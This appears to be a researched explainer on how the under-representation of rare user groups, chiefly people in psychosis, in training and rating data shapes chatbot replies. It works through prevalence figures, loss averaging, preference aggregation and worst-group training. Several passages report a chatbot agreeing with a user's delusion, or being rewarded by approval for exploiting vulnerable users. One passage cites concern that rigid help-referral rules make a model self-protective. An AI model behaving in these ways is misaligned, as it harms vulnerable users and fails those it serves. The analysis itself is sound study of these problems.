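# How the representation of rare user groups in training data affects model behaviour toward them

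## What is a rare user group, and how does training set a model's default behaviour?

Rare user groups are people who make up a small share of an AI model's users or training data and whose needs differ from the majority's, such as people with psychosis, people with impaired speech and blind people. A model's default behaviour is how it responds when nothing in the conversation indicates that the user belongs to such a group. Because most of the training data comes from other people, this behaviour may suit most users but not those in rare groups.

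*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Advice to call the police or go into hiding is sensible if the user has crossed a drug gang and is in real danger. But if he has untreated paranoid schizophrenia and is not being pursued, the same advice treats a false belief as fact and may strengthen it.

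A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes some text *x* and assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to each possible reply *y*. The software then draws a reply from that distribution piece by piece. Both men typed the same *x*, so if the chatbot has no other information, the distribution is the same for both. The wording of the two replies may differ by chance, but not because of which man is in danger. Each man will probably get a model-typical response, one to which the model gives high probability for that input. Garcia and colleagues argue that, for the cartel message, this is the reply that suits a person who really is on the run. To tell the two men apart, the software would need the user's history, his usual state of mind and his present circumstances. A psychiatrist could also observe his face and posture.

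Some messages give clearer evidence of illness than a claim to be fleeing a cartel, which is sometimes true. In a sample exchange in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a user complains that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. This never happens to anyone, so the words alone point to illness, and the sample reply states plainly that no aircraft can do it.

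Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, through false beliefs, hallucinations or badly disordered thinking. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and high energy, often with little sleep, racing thoughts and grand plans. Schizophrenia is a long-term illness with psychosis as a main feature, and "paranoid" means that the delusions concern persecution. The press uses the term "AI psychosis", but *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) argues that this overstates the clinical picture, because the cases so far centre on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features.

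### The stages that shape an answer

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the making of a language model into data acquisition, pretraining, fine-tuning, preference tuning and inference, which is when the model is used. The model can learn something different about a group of people at each stage.

In pretraining, a model starts from random numbers and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large collection of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents this for a current family of six open models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software generated or rewrote them, so they add nothing first-hand from any group of people. *From Tokens To Agents*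 (Barolo, 2026) reports that an older open collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It also states the basic worry about rare groups, which is that patterns over-represented in the data become over-represented in the output, while scarce ones stay scarce. Companies with closed models usually keep the detailed contents of their data private, so outsiders cannot measure how much any group contributed.

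A model can learn a great deal about psychosis at this stage from textbooks, memoirs, newspapers and thrillers, but it can seldom link a text to the kind of person who wrote it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that web text rarely comes with its author's identity attached. For example, the training data may include a frightened forum post by a man with schizophrenia but nothing that connects its phrasing to his diagnosis.

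Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. A pretrained model may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in ordinary text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses this example to explain why post-training exists. The model might likewise continue the cartel message as if it were part of a crime novel.

Post-training commonly begins with example answers. People or existing models write good replies to a range of messages, and developers train the model to imitate them. *Who Put the I in AI?* gives a typical scale of 0.6 billion tokens for this stage, about 0.015% of the 4 trillion used in pretraining. Newer models can get far more. The largest K2-Horizon model had 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, roughly 2% of its pretraining total. A model learns from these examples what a good answer to a given kind of message looks like, provided the examples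 include one. In 2025, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for mental health, some of whom wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts.

Examples written for a rare group can also affect how a model treats everyone else. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They warn that training a model to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might make the model more generally inclined to protect itself instead of meeting the user's needs.

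Developers next train the chatbot on preference data, which record which of two replies someone rated as better. One method uses these data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts such ratings, and then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score well. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the chatbot on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Either way, the chatbot learns whatever the raters approve of, so its behaviour depends on who they are. They are typically crowdworkers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and for one early model OpenAI selected raters who tended to agree with each other. Selecting raters this way favours people who judge as most others do. For one public dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared each pair of replies. They judged only the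 last turn of the conversation, so they never saw what the user did next.

Even small changes in the pool of raters can alter the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers from two such datasets. For 18.6% of prompts, this flipped the majority verdict on whether a reply was harmful. The study was about noise rather than illness, so it doesn't show which way ill raters would have moved the verdicts, but it makes it hard to assume that including them would have changed nothing.

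Reward now comes from other sources as well as human raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For one update of GPT-4o, the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained by reinforcement learning on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The model worked in test environments, and an automatic verifier scored the outcome. Some of these environments included a simulated user, who would have a delusion only if a developer had specified one.

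The last influence comes when the model is used, and it does not change the trained model. The company that runs the chatbot can put standing instructions ahead of the conversation, and the software can add earlier messages or notes from past chats. All of this becomes part of *x*. If the second man wrote last week that his neighbours had hidden microphones in his teeth, and the software supplies that message, the two men's inputs are no longer identical and the replies can differ because of it. This is the only stage at which the model can receive information about a particular person rather than a kind of person.

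The model still receives only limited context about a user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces short safety notes that carry over from one chat to another, but so far the work concentrates on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The notes may not cover a man who fears a cartel and threatens nobody. More history does not always help either. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and may weaken over long ones.

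A model's default behaviour is how training leads it to act when nothing at the time of use distinguishes the user. *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly defines it as "what Claude does absent specific instructions", and suggests imagining the same message sent by 1,000 different people and choosing the reply as a policy for all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. For the cartel message, the 1,000 senders would include people in danger, people with delusions, and presumably some novelists. The best single reply depends on how many there are of each and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a small group can still determine the best reply if the harm to it is bad enough. Anthropic accepts that reasoning for harm to others, and would have Claude refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could misuse the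 answer. Its guidance on harm to the sender is looser. It asks Claude to consider the vulnerability of the people involved, and to take more care in consumer products because vulnerable people are more likely to be using them.

### Rare, vulnerable and protected

A rare user group makes up a small share of users and has different needs from the rest. Left-handed people are a minority, but they don't meet the second condition here because almost any written answer that suits a right-handed reader suits them too. The share also depends on the setting. OpenAI describes conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare" in ChatGPT, but they would be routine in a chatbot for a psychiatric clinic. People with mental illness as a whole are not a rare group, though the severely ill among them are. Garcia and colleagues cite a figure of about 23% of Americans with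 mental illness in 2022, and accept that many of these people interpret words much as anyone else does.

A vulnerable person suffers more from a bad answer, whether or not they belong to a rare group. Teenagers and recently bereaved people are often vulnerable, but they are so numerous that a developer can hardly overlook them for lack of data. A blind engineer may belong to a rare group and be badly served by a chatbot without being in special danger from it. People in acute psychosis are the hardest case because they are both rare and vulnerable.

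Legal protection does not depend on how rare a group is. Discrimination law typically covers race and sex, so it protects women, who are half the population. It often covers schizophrenia as a disability, but it generally does not cover acute intoxication, which Garcia and colleagues list among the states that can distort how a person interprets a chatbot's words. An audit that checks a model's performance only across protected categories can therefore miss a rare group, or fail to distinguish it within a broad category such as "disability".

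### Four senses of representation

To call a group "under-represented in the data" is to say very little until one knows which data. Four things go under the name.

- Text about the group, by anyone: textbooks, news reports, novels.
- Text written by its members, whether or not it mentions that they belong to the group.
- Conversations with its members, such as chat logs or transcripts of therapy sessions.
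- Ratings given by its members, which show what they approve of in a reply.

The first two enter mainly through pretraining. Conversations can supply material for example answers and for tests, and ratings shape the reward. A group can be well represented in one sense and absent in another, and this is probably true of people with psychosis. The medical literature on psychosis is large, but it is far less certain that people write much in public while severely ill. Tahseen (2026), in *When AI Colludes*, suggests that people with severe depression are under-represented or differently represented in public text because they withdraw from social life, but presents this as a clinical hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in any collection. Datasets that describe their raters tend to record demographic facts. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examines one that records education and political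 stance, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) breaks its raters down by nationality, age and gender. Nobody can work out from such records how people with a psychotic illness judged an answer, or whether any took part.

Wang and colleagues measured what can happen when the first sense stands in for the second. They asked four language models from 2023 to answer questions in the role of a person from one of 16 groups. They put similar questions to 3,200 human participants, some of whom answered as themselves while others imitated a group they did not belong to. When asked what life is like for a person with impaired vision, models playing that role gave answers closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. One model in that role answered a question about immigration with a sighted person's idea of what a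 blind person would say, beginning with an expression of regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances" of the border.

The same experiment suggests that rarity is not the only cause. Models playing a White person resembled outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons, a worse result than for impaired vision, although White authors must have written an enormous amount of the training text. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so the passages that do name it come largely from others. The study also examines how models portray people, not how well they serve them. The researchers make no claim about models trained in ways other than the usual prediction of online text, such as pretraining with human feedback or training on a new dataset that links each text to its author's identity.

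Filling all four gaps would still leave a problem specific to illness, which is that patients' own accounts may be unreliable. Tahseen treats this as a separate question from who is in the data, and gives the example of a patient who plays down psychotic symptoms to avoid detention. Ratings have the same problem. Garcia and colleagues note that the man who believes the cartel is after him may well prefer the reply that agrees with him. If his thumbs-up goes into the preference data, it counts in favour of the answer that harms him.

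## How rare are severely ill users, and how much of the training data comes from them?

The most widely quoted figures on severely ill chatbot users come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

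ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated from this that 560,000 users had possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. By December 2026 the weekly total had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. If the percentages stayed the same, both numbers would now be about 50% higher.

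| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes the percentages have stayed the same since October 2025, although people who joined later may differ from earlier users. The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

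For psychosis and mania, the share of messages with possible signs is much smaller than the share of users, because a user is counted after one such message in a week. If the average user sends *m* messages a week, the two percentages imply that a user with possible signs sends about *m*/7 messages that show them. For illustration, if *m* were 21, that would be three messages. This is only a rough guide, since the 0.01% is rounded and the true figure could be almost half higher or lower. In a collection of chat logs, messages with signs of psychosis would be about seven times rarer than users with those signs are among all users. The same calculation does not work for suicide, because the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

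These figures don't measure how many users have a diagnosis. A man whose schizophrenia is under control and who asks ChatGPT for recipes is not included in the 0.07%, and neither is someone in acute psychosis who hides it. A woman who describes her brother's delusions might be included by mistake. The man who wrongly believes that a cartel is after him may or may not be included, since OpenAI's guide to such conversations treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania.

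### Why the estimates are unstable

OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially, because it is still revising its definitions and methods and its users' behaviour is changing. Any detector also misses some real cases and raises some false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many people. When almost nobody has the condition, even a tiny rate of false alarms can produce as many flags as the real cases do.

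Let π be the true share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, *s* the share of those users whom the detector finds, and *f* the share of all other users whom it flags wrongly. The share it flags, *q*, is then

*q* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π), which gives π = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Suppose that *q* is 0.07% and that the detector finds 80% of real cases. If it wrongly flags 0.02% of other users, the true share is about 0.063%. If it wrongly flags 0.06% of them, the true share is about 0.013%. Wrongly flagging four more users in every 10,000 therefore cuts the estimate to a fifth. With a false alarm rate of 0.07%, the detector would produce the same headline figure even if no user showed any signs. These error rates are illustrative, because OpenAI does not give the real ones in its announcement or state whether it corrected its 0.07% for false alarms.

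Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that OpenAI's figures come from its internal classifiers and that nobody has independently verified them. The figures can also change when others cite them. The review puts the share of users with signs of severe distress "including suicidal ideation and delusion" at about 0.15%, but in OpenAI's announcement that percentage covers only suicidal planning or intent, and the figure for psychosis and mania is less than half as large.

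Other published numbers measure different things, so they can't serve as a check. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to language models for mental health, but most of these people may not be severely ill. Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. According to Tahseen, they rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, not whether the user was ill. Hospital records cover patients rather than all users. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one large medical centre involved people in a first episode of psychosis.

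### What is known about the training data

OpenAI could estimate the share of ill users because it has the conversations. Outsiders cannot estimate how much of the training data comes from such users, because leading developers do not publish its composition. Anyone can search an open dataset such as Dolma, but a count from it may not apply to the data used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

Text about severe illness is the easiest kind to count, by searching for words such as "schizophrenia", but the count does not measure the text's quality. *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar, 2023) cites research that found unsupported and sometimes dangerous treatments in online health discussions, and stigmatising language in clinicians' notes on patients. A model trained on a lot of text about schizophrenia could therefore still learn false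 or stigmatising ideas about people who have it. These findings concern the kinds of text a model might learn from, and do not establish how much of it any particular model received.

Text by severely ill people is hard to find because a search for medical terms misses what they write about other subjects. Tahseen hypothesises that people with severe depression are under-represented in training data, based partly on studies that link depressive symptoms to reduced or altered activity on phones and social media. Those studies observed people and did not examine training data, and the pattern may not hold for other illnesses. For example, someone in a manic episode might post far more than a healthy person.

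There is also some evidence that people write publicly about their suicidal thoughts. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to label the conditions explicitly mentioned in questions that researchers use to test health AI. It found 73 questions about suicidal thoughts, 62 of them from a single collection of forum posts. Some of these posts may concern a relative or a crisis long past, but they make it hard to assume that such writing is missing from the web.

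Even if ill people's writing is on the web, it may not reach the model. Tahseen notes that developers filter pages for quality, remove duplicates and choose how much to take from each source, and that these choices materially affect how a model behaves. A typical quality filter scores each page on how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, and drops pages below a threshold. Disorganised writing by someone in acute psychosis would probably score badly. A safety filter that removes pages that mention self-harm methods could also remove an account of recovery from self-harm.

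A filter lowers a group's share of the training data if it removes a larger fraction of the group's pages than of everyone else's. As an invented example, if a group wrote 0.07% of the pages in a collection, and the filter kept 20% of its pages but 40% of everyone else's, the group's share would fall by half, to about 0.035%. A developer could measure the real effect by filtering pages whose authors had disclosed a psychotic illness and comparing the rate of removal with that for other personal writing. A filter can also raise a group's share if it removes advertising and duplicated pages, few of which the group wrote.

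### Conversations and ratings

Conversations between severely ill people and those who help them exist in large numbers, but developers can't access most of them. De Choudhury and colleagues explain that crisis lines seldom record or transcribe calls except to improve their own service, because the lines want to protect confidentiality and callers who know they are being monitored may be less truthful. In 2022 it emerged that Crisis Text Line, an American service that counsels people by text message, had shared conversations with a for-profit spin-off without users' consent. The alarm this caused illustrates why such data may stay scarce, however useful it would be.

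The test questions show a similar gap. Of the 73 that mention suicidal thoughts, only nine came from tests built around conversation, and only five of the 36 that mention self-harm did. Anxiety and depression were far more common, with 685 and 377 questions, but most of those also came from forum posts. A forum post usually sets out a problem all at once, whereas in a conversation the danger may emerge over many messages, and each reply can affect what the person writes next. These counts suggest which kind of material researchers find easy to obtain, but they cannot show what a model learned from, because test questions are not training data.

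Companies that run chatbots have their own users' conversations. At ChatGPT's size, a group that makes up 0.07% of users is hundreds of thousands of people every week, far more than any clinic sees. OpenAI says it uses data from real conversations to understand where risks arise, then post-trains the model to reduce them. It does not say in its announcement how many conversations with ill users, if any, became training examples. Any shortage of such examples at OpenAI would therefore come from privacy, policy or the difficulty of finding the right conversations, rather than from a lack of ill users.

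Outside researchers can only study logs that are open to them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) cites a study of how common mental health discussions are in publicly available AI conversations. These counts cover only people whose chats became public, and someone in a crisis may be especially unwilling to let strangers read theirs. Conversations with people in crisis could therefore make up a smaller share of a public log than of a company's private one.

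OpenAI has published more about the role of experts in rating replies than about the role of patients. Its network includes nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Some of those who worked on mental health rated the safety of replies from different models. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even specialists often disagreed about what a good reply looks like. OpenAI's announcement does not mention raters who had experienced psychosis themselves.

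Clinicians may well judge a reply to a delusion better than a person who holds the delusion, but they are outsiders to the experience and can miss how the reply comes across to someone who is frightened or suspicious. De Choudhury and colleagues open their paper with a paraphrased social media post by a user who felt mocked when ChatGPT told them to get help and said they were not alone. A rater could easily approve that reply as kind and correct.

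### Where the claim of under-representation comes from

Papers on chatbots and mental health often blame bad replies on the scarcity of severe cases in training data. Diel and colleagues, in their August 2026 review of 119 articles, also write that a chatbot may reinforce suicidal thoughts or delusions because its training data under-represents severe cases or is stigmatising, or because the chatbot reflects the user's own biases. They cite one paper for this, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*.

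Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's paper is an ethical argument about how patients come to expect too much of therapy chatbots. It follows a fictional patient called Jane and compares five commercial apps, including Woebot and Wysa. In the section on bias, they warn that an AI system trained only on certain populations may give poor recommendations or fail to recognise risky behaviour. They are mainly concerned there with ethnic and other marginalised minorities, and one of their examples is a cancer system that critics faulted for learning only from American studies. They mention schizophrenia and bipolar disorder elsewhere, in a passage on why such chatbots need human oversight, but do not measure how much of any training dataset came from people with either illness.

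For the broader claim that some groups are under-represented, the review cites De Choudhury and colleagues, among others. Their argument is conditional on the data favouring one demographic group over another, in which case a model's suggestions could worsen inequalities of race or gender. They do discuss schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but they worry there that symptoms differ from person to person and that wrong information could lead to unsuitable treatment. This would be a danger even with a model trained on many cases.

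Diel and colleagues class all 32 of the general papers on possible harms as conceptual and call that body of work speculative. The sentence about training data is better read as a plausible inference than as a finding. Signs of psychosis are rare in ChatGPT's traffic, crisis conversations are mostly private, and some ill people probably write less in public. These are reasons to expect a shortage of training data from severely ill people, but they do not establish its size, or that it exists in every kind of data.

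Whether a group is under-represented also depends on what its share is compared with. Suicidal thoughts appear in 0.39% of the health test questions, nearly eight times the 0.05% of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This comparison is loose, because people ask ChatGPT about everything and the tests cover only health. Even a relatively high share can amount to few questions, and the conversational tests had only nine about suicidal thoughts in total.

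## Why does training on the average neglect rare groups?

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, the model's error averaged over all training examples. Suppose the examples come from *n* groups of people, and group *i* supplies a share αᵢ of them and has an average loss of *L*ᵢ. Training then reduces the quantity

*L* = α₁*L*₁ + α₂*L*₂ + … + αₙ*L*ₙ.

Each group counts toward the average loss in proportion to its share of the examples, so the average can be low even when the loss for a small group is high. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this "representation disparity".

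Suppose a group supplies 0.07% of the examples and has a loss of 10, while everyone else has a loss of 1. The average is 0.9993 × 1 + 0.0007 × 10 = 1.0063, so a tenfold loss in this group raises the average by only about 0.6%. A developer who watched only the average could easily miss it. A change to the model that cut everyone else's loss by 1% but doubled the group's loss to 20 would lower the average to about 1.0033, so ordinary training would favour the change.

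OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Training averages the loss over examples rather than people, so the message figure applies here. If the loss on those messages were ten times the loss on all others, the average would rise by only 0.09%.

### When a small weight does no harm

A group's small weight in the average matters only if the model has to trade that group's loss against another's. If a single setting of the model gives every group its lowest possible loss, that setting also minimises the average, whatever each group's share. A large model can come close to this when the input reveals which group the user belongs to. For example, it can answer Welsh questions in Welsh without giving English speakers worse answers. Similarly, nearly everyone who complains that aircraft are stealing their thoughts is ill, so the best reply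 for ill people is also the best reply to that message on average.

A trade-off can arise because a model has limited capacity to store different patterns. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on how models learn rare facts, reports that limited capacity pushes a model towards general rules at the expense of rare facts, and that larger models lose fewer of them. It also describes dilution, in which rare facts produce weak and erratic signals because a fact's expected effect on each training step is proportional to how often it appears. Later updates from common material often overwrite these signals. The review is about facts rather than groups of people, and limited capacity is probably a weaker explanation for today's largest models than for small ones.

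Even a model with capacity to spare can fail a group if it has seen few examples of it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. An ordinary network learned to classify every training picture correctly. On new pictures it was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% of the time for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. A network can rely on the background, which is a good clue for most pictures, and still memorise the few exceptions. A chatbot might similarly learn that calm, well-spelled messages come from people who are well, because they usually do.

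If two groups send identical messages, neither capacity nor data removes the conflict. For a given input *x*, the prediction with the lowest average loss is a mixture,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(group 1 | *x*) *p*₁(*y* | *x*) + *P*(group 2 | *x*) *p*₂(*y* | *x*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the replies that suit each group. More examples in the same proportions would only make the estimate of the mixture more precise. This is the situation of the two men who write that the cartel is after them.

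### Choosing between two answers to one message

Suppose a developer must pick one of two answers to the cartel message. Answer A treats the threat as real and advises the user to go into hiding. Answer B offers some safety advice, asks what has happened and avoids confirming that anyone is after him. The invented values below show how much good or harm each answer does.

| | Typical sender | Deluded sender |
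|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | −10 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 1 |

If *q* is the share of senders who are deluded, the average value of A is (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*, and that of B is 0.6(1 − *q*) + *q* = 0.6 + 0.4*q*. B is better when 11.4*q* exceeds 0.4, which means when more than about 3.5% of senders are deluded.

If each sender instead casts one vote for the answer that is better for them, A wins until deluded people make up half the senders. When they make up 10%, A still gets 90% of the votes, even though it does slightly more harm than good, with an average value of −0.1 compared with 0.64 for B. A vote doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person. Deluded people may also vote for A because it agrees with them, and then A wins whatever their share.

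The better choice depends on *q*, the share of deluded users among people who send this message. If 0.07% of all users are deluded and they are no more likely than others to write about a cartel, *q* is 0.07% and A is better by either method. If they are 100 times as likely to write it, *q* rises to about 6.5% and B is better by total welfare. With these values, B becomes better by total welfare when deluded users are about 52 times as likely as others to send the message, but it wins the vote only when they are more than 1,400 times as likely. A group that is a tiny share of all users can therefore change which response is better for particular messages, so to choose correctly, a developer would need to estimate *q* for each kind of message.

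### What preference data leave out

Preference training usually combines the judgements of many raters without recording their circumstances. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for poorer students. Their ratings train the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This spares most users a small annoyance, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

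They also prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of replies, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers a reply to each of the alternatives. With two replies this is a majority vote, but with three or more, the ranking of any two can depend on which others are included. Suppose the developer adds a rambling answer C to the cartel example. Typical senders rank the answers A, B, C, and deluded senders, judging by their own interests, rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with probability 1 − *q*, for a total of 2(1 − *q*). B beats A with probability *q* and always beats C, for a total of 1 + *q*. B now wins once *q* passes one third instead of one half, although no one's preference between A and B has changed.

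Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, because catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

Their proof assumes that each rater always picks the reply he prefers. Real choices are less consistent, and the inconsistency carries some information about the stakes. Preference training commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person chooses *x* over *y* with probability

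1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))),

where *u* is the value of each answer to that person and β is how reliably he picks the better one. Someone who slightly prefers A will often choose B by accident, while someone whom A would badly harm will hardly ever choose A. In the cartel example with two answers, B then wins the vote at a lower share of deluded senders: about 16.5% if β is 1, and 3.8% if β is 0.1, close to the 3.5% that total welfare requires. As β grows, the threshold returns to 50%.

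Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much is lost under this model. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value a training method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. Values run from 0 to 1. If each person compares only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

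in some population. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. They find that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a chatbot against a reward model, can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β when training keeps the chatbot close to its pretrained version.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They study a version that limits how extreme the learned rewards can be. Its distortion grows only in proportion to β, provided that the responses people compare are sampled independently from the pre-RLHF model. The dispute is about the average over all users, so even if RLHF does well by that measure, it could still serve a small group badly.

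In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, trained one reward model on all the ratings, and varied the ratio between the groups. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. At that ratio, accuracy for the larger group was 71.6%.

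A group therefore need not be rare to be served badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* also suggests this, by deriving a lower bound on how badly a single reward serves a group. The bound is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share, and to a measure of how distinctive the group's preferences are. Shrinking a group from 10% to 0.07% raises 1 − η only from 0.9 to 0.9993. The actual harm may grow faster than the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect a very rare group to be served much worse than a larger minority with equally distinctive preferences.

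Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context without knowing who the raters are. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree for reasons missing from the input, and the developer can then favour replies whose worst plausible score is still acceptable. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores reduced this to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. In that dataset, though, each kind of rater supplied half the comparisons. If deluded people gave only 0.07% of the ratings for a message, their low scores could lie well below the 1% mark and have almost no effect on it.

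### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues describe how a small group can become smaller still. Developers retrain many systems on data from current users, and people who get poor results are more likely to stop using them. If *N* is the number of users from a group in one round, the expected number in the next round is

*N* × ν(*L*) + *b*,

where *L* is the group's loss, ν(*L*) is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and *b* is the number of newcomers. Suppose that 100 newcomers from each of two groups arrive every round, and that the fraction who leave equals the system's error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 1,000 users, and one with a 20% error rate at 500. The next model then learns from half as many people in the second group, which may raise its error rate again.

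The loop can begin even when two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy. In one simulation, random fluctuations left one such group with slightly fewer users. Retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one supplied almost none of the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tried this with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions on different proportions of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets using the software. The workers reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate the effect over time, so they did not observe anyone leaving a real service. They also assigned the type of tweet, so a worker typing African-American English did not necessarily speak it.

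For severely ill people, the feedback loop could either reduce or increase the data they supply. The user who felt mocked when ChatGPT told them to get help might well stop using it. A man whose chatbot agrees that the cartel is after him may return more often and supply more data. Training on user approval may even reward a model for exploiting such people, which is a different problem from having too little data from them.

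### Training for the worst-served group

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by the inverse of its group's share. For a group at 0.07%, each example would count about 1,400 times as much as one from the majority. Worst-group training changes the goal itself. A standard version, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the model settings θ that achieve

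min over θ of max over *i* of *L*ᵢ(θ),

the lowest possible loss for whichever group has the highest. In practice, the software keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group according to its loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the model with them.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often does little by itself. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, so the loss is almost zero in every group and there is no worst group to favour. The method worked once they prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large parameter values or by stopping training early. They tested it on the bird pictures, on recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs (where blond men were the smallest group), and on judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. The accuracies on new examples, with each method tuned,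 were as follows.

| Task | Average: ordinary | Average: reweighted | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: reweighted | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

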